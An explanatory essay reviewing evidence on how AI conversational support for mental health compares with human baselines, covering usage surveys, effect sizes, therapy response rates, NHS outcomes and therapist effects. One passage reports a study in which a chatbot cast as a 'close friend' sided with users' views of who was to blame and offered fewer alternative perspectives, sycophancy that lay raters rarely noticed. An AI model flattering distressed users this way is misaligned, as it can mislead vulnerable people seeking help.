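# Which human baseline should AI conversational support be judged against?

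## What does it mean to judge an AI helper against people?

An AI helper is an AI system that holds supportive or therapeutic conversations with a person in distress. Some companies build systems for this purpose, but many people use ChatGPT to discuss what they might otherwise have told a counsellor. Researchers usually judge this help against a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people who do the same job. There are several human baselines, and the result depends on which one is used. The same AI conversation can be worse than one with an ideal therapist, about as good as one with an average therapist, and better than no help at all. These findings are compatible, but reporting only one can make the AI look like a failure or a great success.

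### What AI helpers are, and who uses them

The oldest kind is the scripted chatbot. Its developers write the replies in advance, and a decision tree picks among them according to what the user enters. Woebot, which dates from 2017, was the best-known example until its maker discontinued the app in 2025. It delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and avoidance). *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) describes the field's later move to large language models (LLMs), which compose each reply afresh using patterns learned from large amounts of text. Even Wysa, another scripted chatbot, now has a generative component inside its fixed framework. Developers give up some control when they switch from scripts to LLMs. A script keeps the treatment on course,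 but its stilted language often makes it harder for users to bond with the chatbot, according to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials).

Purpose-built therapy systems run on an LLM that developers have trained or instructed to conduct something like therapy. Examples include Therabot, from researchers at Dartmouth College, and Ash, a commercial product from Slingshot AI. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also run on LLMs, but their makers designed them for any task. The two categories overlap in practice. On Character.AI, a general platform where users chat with invented characters, people have reportedly had nearly 20 million chats with a character named "Licensed CBT Therapist".

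It matters whether a study tested a tool made for mental health or a general assistant. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) pointed out that the studies suggesting benefits had looked at mental health tools, and that research on general assistants had used methods too weak for strong conclusions. A good result for a mental health tool such as Therabot is therefore only indirect evidence about general assistants such as ChatGPT, which are probably what most people use.

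How many people use AI for emotional support depends heavily on the wording of the survey. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled a nationally representative sample in February and March 2026 and found that 16% of adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, rising to 28% of those aged 18 to 29. Much of this was looking things up, and only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they might with a companion. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports a similar figure, with 10% of US adults saying in February 2026 that they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. One in ten adults is a reasonable figure for the United States in early 2026.

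The share is higher among younger people, and it is rising. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%, according to The Washington Times (2026).

British figures look much larger, mostly because the questions were different. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 8% did so weekly, but it counted companionship and social interaction too. Enock and Margetts found 31% in *Large Language Models in the UK*, but only among people who regularly use LLMs. Estimates from other studies of the general adult population range from 24% to 47%, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental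 Health Support*. Among adults with a past or present mental health condition, an American study found 49% and a Dutch one 38%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users also have no therapist. In the KFF poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% against 14%). Among people who had used AI for any health question, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. For some of them, the realistic alternative to the AI helper may be no help at all.

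### Effect size, response rate and the comparison group

Suppose a trial recruits people with depression and measures their symptoms with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. Their average score is 18 at the start and 10 after eight weeks with an AI helper.

The AI helper can't be credited with all 8 points, because people tend to seek help when they are at their worst and many would have improved anyway. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an earlier estimate that spontaneous recovery accounts for nearly a third of the improvement in depression. So the trial also needs a control condition, which is whatever the comparison group receives, and must assign people to the groups at random. In the example, one comparison group is on a waiting list and gets nothing until the trial is over, and its average falls to 16. Another gets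 usual care, meaning whatever the local health service normally provides, and its average falls to 14.

The effect size is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Researchers write it as *d*, or as *g* when they have corrected it for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example is 6, the AI helper's effect size is (16 − 10) / 6 = 1.0 against the waiting list and (14 − 10) / 6 = 0.67 against usual care. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, so the AI helper's effect is large against the waiting list and moderate against usual care, although its users' average score is 10 in both comparisons.

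The response rate, which is easier to picture, is the share of patients whose symptoms fall by at least half. In the example, that means a final score of 9 or lower. If the final scores follow a bell curve, about 43 in 100 users of the AI helper respond. The cut-off is blunt, because a person who goes from 18 to 10 has improved a great deal but still counts as a non-responder.

Now add two more comparison groups, one treated by average therapists and one by an imaginary ideal therapist.

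| Comparison group | Average score after eight weeks | Responders per 100 | Effect size of the AI helper against this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 16 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Usual care | 14 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Average therapists | 10 | 43 | 0 |
| Ideal therapist | 7 | 63 | −0.5 |

The AI helper's results are the same in every row, with an average of 10 and 43 responders. Only the comparison changes, and the effect size ranges from strongly positive to clearly negative.

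The numbers in the first two rows are made up, but real trials show a gap between them too. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials of human-supported therapy with 41,480 participants. The average effect size was 0.95 in trials that used a waiting list and 0.63 in trials that used usual care. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two sets of trials, which suggests that it didn't arise because the waiting-list trials tested better therapies or recruited patients who were easier to treat. Measured from their own starting points, treated patients improved by about the same amount in both sets of trials, but patients in usual care improved by 0.64 standard deviations and patients on waiting lists by only 0.37.

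The reason waiting-list patients improve so little is less certain. Usual care often includes some actual treatment, which must be part of the reason. People who know their turn is coming may also put off changing until it does, an explanation Cuijpers and colleagues mention but could not test. Whatever the cause, the distortion is large. In an earlier analysis by the same group, the difference between a waiting list and usual care was 0.29, about the same as the advantage of antidepressants over placebo (0.30).

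Software shows the same pattern. *Is computerised CBT really helpful for adult depression?*, a 2013 meta-analysis, found an effect size of 0.63 against waiting lists and 0.23 against usual care. The effect tends to be smaller still when the comparison is another active treatment, so an effect size near zero can mean either that a treatment is useless or that it works about as well as another effective one.

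Effect sizes from trials with different control conditions therefore should not be compared directly, though they often are. In *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, Campbell compares Therabot's effect on depression after four weeks (0.845) with a figure for antidepressants (0.31) and remarks that the chatbot's effects exceed those commonly reported for the drugs. But Therabot's comparison group was on a waiting list, whereas patients in the comparison groups of drug trials usually take a placebo, see a doctor and have some reason to expect that they will get better. The two numbers may differ because Therabot is more effective or because its comparison group received so much less, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

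### Good conversation, satisfied users, fewer symptoms

The invented trial measured outcome, that is, whether symptoms improved. Much of the research on AI helpers instead measures conversation quality or user experience. In studies of conversation quality, trained raters judge what the AI wrote, sometimes against replies by therapists and without knowing which is which. Studies of user experience ask whether people found the conversation helpful, felt understood or would come back. Each measure has its own human baseline, and an AI helper can match people on one and not on another.

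Users' experience of a reply can differ from its quality because the features that make a reply pleasant are not always the ones that make it sound. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model agreed more often with the poster's account of who was to blame and offered fewer other ways of seeing the situation, while as a therapist it did the reverse. Raters without clinical training noticed such agreement in only 60% of the cases where both clinically trained raters did, and rated the two roles as similarly helpful and desirable.

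So a user survey would have missed a difference that clinicians could see. It is unclear whether that difference does any harm, because Chi and colleagues looked at single replies and didn't follow anyone up, and the person venting is sometimes right about who was to blame. The researchers' worry is based on older studies of co-rumination, in which friends warmly discuss a problem over and over and feel worse as a result.

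Inferring outcomes from people's experiences is no safer. In the survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. In the KFF poll, 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. But neither survey had a comparison group, and a person who would have recovered anyway can sincerely credit the chatbot. In the invented trial, any number of the 57 non-responders might have given the AI helper the top rating.

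The clearest test so far of whether following good advice makes people better off is an AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem (health, career or a relationship) or, as a control, about hobbies. Reviewers judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter blocked those before anyone read them. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Yet their well-being was no better than that of the people who had discussed hobbies, and right after the conversation it had been slightly worse.

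The trial shows that safe advice and users willing to follow it are not enough to establish a benefit, but it does not show that AI support is useless. The hobby group also had a friendly conversation with a chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about how either conversation compares with none. It also tested only one short session with an older model, and the participants were members of the general public, many of whom were not very distressed to begin with.

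How people feel in the moment is a poor guide to whether support has helped them. Someone who panics on buses may feel much better after an evening of reassurance and go on avoiding buses. Riding one may be what helps, even though it is unpleasant. The American Psychological Association makes a related point when it contrasts chatbots designed to agree with their users with clinicians trained both to support and to challenge. A clumsy reply that gets a person out of the house could also do more good than a graceful one.

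Therapy may help through common factors, specific techniques, or both. Common factors are ingredients that most therapies share, such as the expectation of getting better and the therapeutic alliance. The alliance is the bond between patient and helper, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. The American Psychological Association calls it one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment, although researchers dispute how far it causes the success. A specific technique is a procedure from a particular therapy, such as graded exposure, in which someone who panics on buses starts by riding one stop and works up to a full journey. An AI helper can explain such a plan in seconds, but the patient still has to carry it out.

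Two questions remain, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether an AI helper should have to meet a fixed standard of quality or safety, whatever people themselves achieve, or only match typical practice, meaning the average performance of those who now provide the help under ordinary conditions. The second is which ingredients of therapy an AI can supply.

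## How well does ordinary psychotherapy work, and how much do therapists differ?

To compare an AI helper with typical practice, we need to know what typical practice achieves, and there is plenty of evidence. In *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (2026), the Dutch psychologist Pim Cuijpers, whose Amsterdam group maintains databases of therapy trials, puts the number of randomised trials at more than 1,000. England's health service also publishes its patients' outcomes every month. Therapy helps the average patient, but more than half of patients do not respond, and a patient's chances depend partly on which therapist they happen to see.

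### Response rates in trials

The broadest set of response rates comes from Cuijpers, Miguel, Ciharova and colleagues (2024), who pooled 441 trials with 33,881 adults diagnosed by clinical interview in *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies for eight mental disorders*. Each trial compared a therapy with a waiting list, usual care or a placebo pill. They excluded unguided self-help, so every treatment had some human involvement. Treatment lasted about 12 sessions on average.

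| Disorder | Response with therapy | Response in control group | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 19% | 4.8 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 38% | 10% | 4.8 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | 38% | 5% | 2.4 |
| Panic disorder | 38% | 16% | 5.0 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 36% | 15% | 5.2 |
| Social anxiety disorder | 32% | 12% | 4.8 |
| Specific phobia | 32% | 9% | 4.6 |
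| Borderline personality disorder | 24% | 15% | 14.2 (difference not statistically significant) |

The number needed to treat is how many people must have therapy for one more to respond than would have in the control group. The researchers calculated it from the control group's response rate and the relative risk, which is the response rate with therapy divided by the control group's rate. For depression, these are 0.19 and 2.09, so the number needed to treat is 1 / (0.19 × (2.09 − 1)) = 4.8. Roughly, of every five depressed patients who have therapy, one responds because of it, one would have responded anyway, and three don't respond.

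The response rates in the control column matter as much as those in the therapy column. Therapy has the same response rate in OCD as in panic disorder, but the number needed to treat is half as large in OCD because people with OCD so rarely improve that much without treatment. If an AI helper achieved a 38% response rate in both disorders, the OCD result would be much stronger evidence that it had an effect.

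Therapy appears to fail only for borderline personality disorder, possibly because those trials compared it with a stronger alternative. All 21 used usual care, which for this disorder typically means intensive treatment, whereas between 71% and 96% of trials for anxiety disorders used a waiting list.

Fewer than half of patients respond, however dropouts are counted. The researchers counted everyone who dropped out as a non-responder, which can understate the response rate, since some people leave because they feel better. But when they assumed instead that every dropout had responded, the rate rose only to 48% for depression and 49% for PTSD, and it was lower for the other six disorders.

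The researchers estimated the response rates from each trial's average scores and standard deviations, much as we did for the invented trial in the previous section. In earlier checks, such estimates correlated at 0.94 or better with the true rates, so the error is probably small. The cut-off for response, a 50% fall in symptoms, is more questionable. It is the convention in depression research, but nobody has shown that it is right for a phobia.

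These figures are for adults, but AI helpers are most popular with young people. For depressed children and adolescents, *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* reports a response rate of 39% with therapy and 24% in control groups about two months after the start. The gap is narrower than in adults because young people in control groups got better more often than adults did. In the most rigorous trials, the response rate with therapy was only 28%, but that figure is imprecise because there were few such trials.

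### What happens when the trials get stricter

A companion project, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, 2025), measured effect sizes only for CBT. It used the same methods for 11 disorders, with 375 trials and 32,968 patients. The effect size ranged from 0.31 for bipolar disorder to 1.27 for PTSD. It was 0.84 for depression and 1.17 for specific phobias, according to Psychiatric News' *CBT Most Effective for PTSD, Specific Phobias* (2025).

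The comparison groups differed between disorders, so these results don't rank the disorders by how treatable they are. Most of the trials in bipolar and psychotic disorders compared CBT with usual care, while most of those in PTSD and the anxiety disorders used waiting lists. CBT's effect size was above 0.94 against a waiting list for every disorder with such trials, and ranged from 0.22 to 1.13 against usual care.

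Therapy's advantage also shrinks when the comparison group gets a real treatment. In *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions in treating bulimia nervosa*, Sioziou, Stefanou and colleagues confirmed that CBT clearly beats a waiting list for bulimia and binge-eating disorder, but its advantage was much smaller over an active comparison such as a self-help programme. The smaller advantage may be more relevant here, since an AI helper could deliver self-help material at very little cost.

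The quality of the trials also affects the result. Reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether staff could have influenced who went into which group, whether the people measuring symptoms knew who had been treated, and how the trial handled data from patients who dropped out. *One therapy, many disorders*, The Mental Elf's commentary on the project, points out that only 10% of the 375 CBT trials had a low risk of bias and 56% had a high risk. Without the high-risk trials, CBT's effects on OCD and bipolar disorder were no longer statistically significant. That is partly because fewer trials remained, so it doesn't mean that CBT fails in OCD, but the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests.

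Depression has enough good trials to show how much risk of bias affects the results. In the comparison of waiting lists with usual care described earlier, Cuijpers and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.77 across all 333 depression trials, but 0.62 across those with a low risk of bias. In the low-risk trials, 37% of patients responded to therapy, compared with 42% across all trials, and the number needed to treat was 6.4 rather than 4.8.

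Researchers and journals are less likely to publish a disappointing result, especially from a small trial. If most published small trials report large benefits and few report little or none, statisticians infer that some trials are missing and estimate what the average would be with them included. For depression, this adjustment lowers the effect size from 0.77 to 0.43. It involves guesswork, since small trials might show larger benefits for other reasons, such as more careful treatment. I would treat 0.43 as a cautious estimate and 0.77 as almost certainly too high.

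If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.95 (the waiting-list figure for depression) means that a randomly chosen treated person has about a 75% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen person from the control group. With an effect size of 0.43, the chance is about 62%. It would be 50% if therapy made no difference.

*Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* tested how much the estimated benefit of therapy depends on which trials researchers include. It used a "multiverse" analysis, which repeats the meta-analysis under thousands of different but defensible choices. The average effect size was 0.66 across analyses of trials that compared therapy with a waiting list, and 0.52 across analyses of trials that compared it with usual care. The estimate varied a good deal with these choices, but on average therapy had a moderate benefit.

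### What happens in ordinary clinics

Trials differ from typical practice because their therapists often get extra training and supervision, and their patients have agreed to take part in research. The best large source on routine care is NHS Talking Therapies, a free service in England that treats people with anxiety or depression using therapies recommended by the national guideline body. It asks patients to fill in symptom questionnaires, so it has outcomes for hundreds of thousands of people a year.

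The service has its own measures of success. Patients are "at caseness" if their symptoms are severe enough to count as a clinical case. They have recovered if they were at caseness at the start of treatment but not at the end. They have reliably improved if their scores got better by more than a set amount, and reliably recovered if they meet both conditions.

In June 2026, 48.1% of patients reliably recovered and 68.5% reliably improved, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026). The national targets are 50% and 68% respectively, according to NHS England's release for March 2026.

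The 48.1% figure doesn't show that ordinary clinics do better than research clinics, because it measures reliable recovery, while the 42% figure from depression trials measures response. Suppose the cut-off for caseness is 10 points and a fall of 6 points is reliable. A patient who goes from 14 to 8 has reliably recovered but has not responded, because 8 is more than half of 14. A patient who goes from 24 to 12 has responded but has not recovered, because 12 is still above the cut-off. A service with many mildly ill patients can therefore have a high recovery rate without changing anyone's symptoms very much.

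The NHS figures also have no control group, so we can't attribute the whole 48.1% to the service. Subtracting the 19% of people who responded in the control groups of depression trials wouldn't correct for this, because the measures differ.

Dropout makes a larger difference. The service calculates outcomes only for people who finish a course of treatment, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25*. A course can be as short as two sessions, according to Wells, in *Exploring the relationship between psychotropic medication usage and Talking Therapies treatment outcomes*. In the year to March 2025, about 1.21 million referrals led to a first appointment and 670,419 to a finished course, according to the NHS England report. The second total is roughly 55% of the first, although the two don't cover exactly the same people.

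In June 2026, NHS England counted 160,175 referrals that ended, 58,029 of them with a finished course of treatment. Of those, 26,698 ended in reliable recovery, which is about one in six of all the referrals that ended. One in six understates the success rate, because many of the others never began treatment, some needed a different service, and some probably got better after one appointment. But 48.1% overstates the chances for somebody deciding whether to ask for a referral. PoliticsHome reported therapists' accusation that NHS England's data misrepresent the hundreds of thousands of people who drop out.

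Dropout is lower in trials, where staff work hard to keep people. In the 2025 project, dropout from the CBT groups ranged from 8% for specific phobia to 24% for PTSD. For most disorders, people left the control groups about as often, so the therapy itself probably wasn't driving them away. The exceptions were PTSD and binge-eating disorder, where dropout from CBT was 1.7 and 1.9 times as high as from the control condition. CBT for PTSD often involves going back over the trauma, which may lead some people to quit.

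A company that reports how much users of its AI app improved after four weeks, and counts only those still using it, has made the same choice as the NHS. If the measures match, its figure can be compared with the NHS's 48.1%, but not with the 42% from trials, which counts every dropout as a failure.

It is harder to find out whether patients in ordinary clinics get the treatment that worked in the trials. The monthly figures include the number of sessions but no rating of what therapists did in them. Patients who finish a course have 8.4 sessions on average, compared with 10.6 in the depression trials and 11.3 in the generalised anxiety trials. Some of that gap comes from people who left after two or three sessions, so the gap is weak evidence that therapists are cutting treatments short.

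### How much therapists differ

The results so far are averages over thousands of therapists. The therapist effect is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that depends on which therapist they saw. If it were zero, the choice of therapist would make no difference to patients' outcomes.

Differences between therapists are usually estimated to explain about 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes. This estimate comes from Baldwin and Imel's meta-analysis of 45 studies, which *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* summarises alongside individual studies that put the figure at 8% and even 17%. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* reports that an older meta-analysis found 8.6%, while some recent trials in which every therapist followed the same protocol for the same disorder detected no therapist effect.

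Therapists can differ substantially even if they account for only 5% of the variance in patients' outcomes, because variance is measured in squared units. If they account for 5%, the standard deviation of therapists' average results is √0.05, or about 0.22 of the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. The average results of a therapist one standard deviation above the mean and a therapist one below it therefore differ by about 0.45 of the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. This is as large as the cautious estimate of therapy's effect on depression.

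In the invented trial from the previous section, average therapists' patients ended up at 10, and 43 in 100 responded. If the therapist effect is 5%, patients of a therapist who is better than about five in six colleagues would end up at 8.7 on average, and about 52 in 100 would respond. Patients of a therapist who is worse than about five in six colleagues would end up at 11.3 on average, and about 34 in 100 would respond.

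By the same arithmetic, the imaginary ideal therapist, whose patients reached an average of 7, would be rare. That result is half a patient standard deviation better than average, or about 2.2 therapist standard deviations. If therapists' results follow a bell curve, roughly one therapist in 80 is that good, so most patients will never meet one.

Another reason not to dismiss 5% is that therapy as a whole explains only a modest share of the variance. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* cites about 20% for therapy against a waiting list. A standard conversion gives a similar result. With groups of equal size, an effect size *d* accounts for *d*² / (*d*² + 4) of the variance, which is 18% for an effect size of 0.95 and only 9% for 0.63, the effect size against usual care. Most of the variation in how patients fare comes from the patients themselves,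 their circumstances and measurement error.

We can be less sure about any particular therapist than these averages suggest. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* ranked 61 therapists by how much their patients improved and found a therapist effect of 5.8%. The average patient improved by 7.8 points on the study's scale. Patients of a therapist one standard deviation above average would improve by 9.3 points, and patients of a therapist one standard deviation below would improve by 6.4. Only 8 of the 61 therapists were clearly better than average in the statistical analysis, and 10 were clearly worse. The other 43 could not be distinguished from the average, because a therapist with a few dozen patients may get good or bad results by chance.

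Patients outside trials also don't go to therapists at random. A clinic may send its hardest cases to its best therapist, whose results then look ordinary. Researchers adjust for how ill patients were at the start, but questionnaires don't capture everything that makes a case hard, so the estimate could be too high or too low. I take 5% as a reasonable middle value. The gap between the better and the worse therapist would be 0.35 at 3% and 0.57 at 8%, so it matters whom you see in either case.

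The type of treatment may affect how much therapists differ. In a Dutch trial, 59 therapists gave 254 depressed adults 16 sessions of either CBT, which followed a manual, or psychodynamic therapy, which left the therapist more freedom. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* reports a therapist effect of 2% to 6% in CBT and 10% to 16% in psychodynamic therapy. Following a manual may have helped weaker therapists avoid mistakes, or stopped gifted ones from doing better. But the difference between the treatments was statistically significant on only one of the outcome measures, so another trial is needed to test whether the type of treatment matters.

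### Do experience and training help?

The evidence suggests that experience does not explain why some therapists get better results than others. Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists and 6,591 of their patients over an average of nearly five years. They compared each therapist's results with that therapist's earlier results, so differences between generations of therapists could not distort the finding. On average, the therapists' outcomes got very slightly worse as they gained experience.

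The decline was tiny, and some therapists did improve. Fewer patients also quit early as therapists gained experience, which is a benefit and may explain part of the decline, if the patients who now stayed were harder to help. We can't learn much from the study about therapists' first months of practice, when they probably learn fastest. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ten years on the job makes someone a much better therapist. One plausible reason experience helps so little is that therapists seldom find out how their patients would have done with someone else, so they have little to learn from.

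*Specific vs Nonspecific Factors in Psychotherapy* (Strupp and Hadley, 1979) tested whether professional training improves outcomes. Experienced psychotherapists treated one group of troubled male students, while college professors known for their warmth and understanding talked with another. On average, the professors' students improved as much as the therapists' did.

This result is too weak to prove that therapists need no training, though people still cite it for that. Each group had only about 15 students, so the margin of error on the effect size is about 0.7 in either direction. The therapists could have been moderately or even considerably better without the experiment detecting it. The professors were also hand-picked, and they saw only young men with fairly common problems.

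The SUMMIT trial, which was much larger, gives firmer evidence on one treatment, behavioural activation, which helps people return step by step to activities that are rewarding or important to them. *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers in the United States and Canada had weekly sessions, half with a specialist and half with a non-specialist. According to the trial's protocol, *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, the specialists were psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers with at least five years' experience of therapy, and the non-specialists were nurses and midwives with no formal training in mental health care.

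SUMMIT was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by no more than a margin set in advance, in this case 0.89 points on a 30-point depression questionnaire. After three months, women who had seen a non-specialist averaged 9.27 and those who had seen a specialist averaged 8.91, down from nearly 16 at the start. The difference was 0.36 points, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.86, so the non-specialists narrowly met the test. The results for anxiety were similar.

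The trial also tested whether fidelity matters, meaning how closely a provider follows the behavioural activation manual. Raters gave the nurses and midwives higher fidelity scores than the specialists, perhaps because the specialists had older habits to fall back on. But fidelity had no detectable relationship with how depressed or anxious the women were at three months. So following the manual more closely doesn't necessarily mean that a professional or an AI helper is doing a better job.

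The non-specialists in SUMMIT were health professionals who had learned one short, simple treatment, and an expert in it supervised them throughout, so the trial doesn't show that anybody can do therapy. The researchers had also screened the women first and referred some to specialised care. Someone has to do that screening, and long training may be most useful for it. The trial also had no untreated group, so part of the seven-point improvement would have happened anyway.

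Smaller studies of non-specialists have had less consistently good results. *Bridging Gaps in Perinatal Mental Health* reviews five studies of non-specialists, including SUMMIT. Three had good results, and two had mixed or unclear ones.

Before the women in SUMMIT knew whom they would see, 61% said they preferred a specialist, 2% preferred a non-specialist, and the rest didn't mind. An AI helper faces at least as much scepticism as a non-specialist, but SUMMIT suggests that such preferences can be a poor guide to who will help.

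### Is "mediocre" a fair word?

Whether human therapy is mediocre depends on what one compares it with. A reader who judges it mediocre from the evidence so far might conclude that an AI helper could match it without being very good.

Compared with no treatment, therapy roughly doubles the response rate in depression and triples it in PTSD. Untreated depression sometimes lifts, but not often in the short run. *Benefits of group compassion-focused therapy for treatment-resistant depression* cites a review in which 12.5% of untreated patients were in remission, meaning almost free of symptoms, within 12 weeks. Some patients get worse during therapy, but the average effect is clearly positive.

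Therapy works about as well as medication. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* describes a 2022 review of meta-analyses that excluded waiting-list trials and found effect sizes of 0.34 for psychotherapies and 0.36 for medications. *The efficacy of psychotherapy, pharmacotherapy and their combination on functioning* reports a slightly larger effect for therapy (0.43) than for drugs (0.31) on how well depressed people manage at work and in daily life. I would not make much of that difference, since drug trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, which is a harder test.

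Psychotherapy's results are disappointing for patients who want to get well. About three in five depressed patients don't respond to a course of therapy, even in trials. Switching to another kind of therapy may not help, since the main types work about equally well on average for most disorders. The results for whole populations are also disappointing. Far more people are treated for depression and anxiety than a generation ago, yet these disorders have not become less common. Cuijpers estimates that even good care for everyone would remove only about 40% of the burden of mental disorders.

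Better therapists would only partly solve this problem. If every patient in the invented trial saw the better therapist, who outperforms five in six colleagues, the response rate would rise from 43% to 52%. That would be a real gain for nine patients in every hundred, but 48 would still not respond.

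## Is it the relationship or the technique that helps?

The college professors in Strupp and Hadley's small experiment and the nurses and midwives in the SUMMIT trial helped people about as much as experienced therapists did. Perhaps people benefit from things a kind professor can also offer, such as caring attention and a reason to expect improvement. But the nurses and midwives had also learned a technique, and that may be what helped. Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this for 90 years. The answer matters for AI helpers because software can obviously explain and organise many techniques, but it is much less clear whether it can offer a relationship.

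### The Dodo bird verdict

*The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) traces the dispute to the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig. In 1936 he observed that very different therapies seemed to get similar results, and suggested that they worked through what they had in common. He compared them to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the Dodo declares that everybody has won the race. Researchers still use the term "Dodo bird verdict" for the claim that all therapies work about equally well.

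Rosenzweig had clinical impressions but no randomised trials. By 1975 there were enough comparative studies for Lester Luborsky and colleagues to count how often one therapy beat another, and in most comparisons neither did better. Counting is crude, though, because a small trial that misses a real difference counts as a tie.

The psychologist Bruce Wampold and colleagues replaced the count with a meta-analysis in 1997. They included only comparisons between "bona fide" therapies, meaning treatments based on psychological principles, seriously proposed to the profession (in a manual, for instance) and delivered by trained therapists. This rule excludes comparison treatments that researchers designed to do worse, such as sessions in which the therapist may only nod and repeat what the patient said.

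Pooling comparisons of any therapy with any other requires an arbitrary choice of sign. If psychodynamic therapy beats CBT by 0.3, the result can be recorded as +0.3 or −0.3. When Wampold's group chose the signs at random, the results clustered around zero about as tightly as they would if no therapy were better than any other. When they counted every difference as positive, the average was about 0.2. That is an upper limit on the true average difference, because chance differences no longer cancel out. In a trial with 26 patients in each group, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.22 on average by chance.

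### Wampold's contextual model

To explain why the therapies get equal results, Wampold developed a theory of what they share, which he called the contextual model. He contrasted it with the "medical model", in which a therapy works somewhat like a drug, by correcting a particular fault. Under the medical model, cognitive therapy relieves depression by changing the mistaken beliefs that keep it going.

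In the contextual model, patient and therapist first need a basic bond. *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?*, a 2015 paper by Wampold excerpted in *Common Factors (Wampold)* (2018), points out that people judge whether someone is trustworthy within a tenth of a second of seeing their face. The patient also has to decide whether the therapist has the necessary expertise. Therapy can then help in three ways.

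1. **A real relationship.** The patient has regular, honest contact with an empathic person. Wampold thinks this is healing in itself, especially for people whose other relationships are poor.
2. **Expectations.** The therapist gives a believable explanation of what is wrong and what can be done about it, and the patient starts to expect that the treatment will work.
3. **Healthy actions.** The treatment gets the patient to do something beneficial, such as seeing friends again or thinking about setbacks less harshly.

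A therapist might tell the person from the first section who panics on buses that the panic comes from mistaking a racing heart for a heart attack, and that riding buses will show the fear to be unfounded. On the medical model, riding the bus helps by correcting that mistake. On the contextual model, the explanation has already helped by giving the patient hope, and the bus ride is one of several healthy actions that a convincing treatment could have led to.

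Technique still matters in the contextual model, although Wampold denies that it matters much which credible treatment the patient gets. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes the conditions that Wampold and his co-author Zac Imel set for an effective treatment. The client must accept the treatment's rationale and believe that the therapist understands and has the expertise to help. The therapist must believe in the treatment, and it must contain actions that lead to healthy change. A sympathetic listener who offers no treatment can help only through the first route.

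### How closely does the alliance track recovery?

Most of the evidence for the relationship comes from studies of the therapeutic alliance. Patients rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other", and researchers check whether patients who give higher ratings do better. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples of face-to-face therapy with about 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

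A correlation of 0.278 means that alliance and outcome share about 8% of their variance (0.278² = 0.077). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of patients with a below-average alliance. The association is modest but very consistent. It was about the same size in CBT, psychodynamic therapy and counselling, and only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation. Across 23 samples of therapy delivered by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was 0.275, so it doesn't depend on meeting in person.

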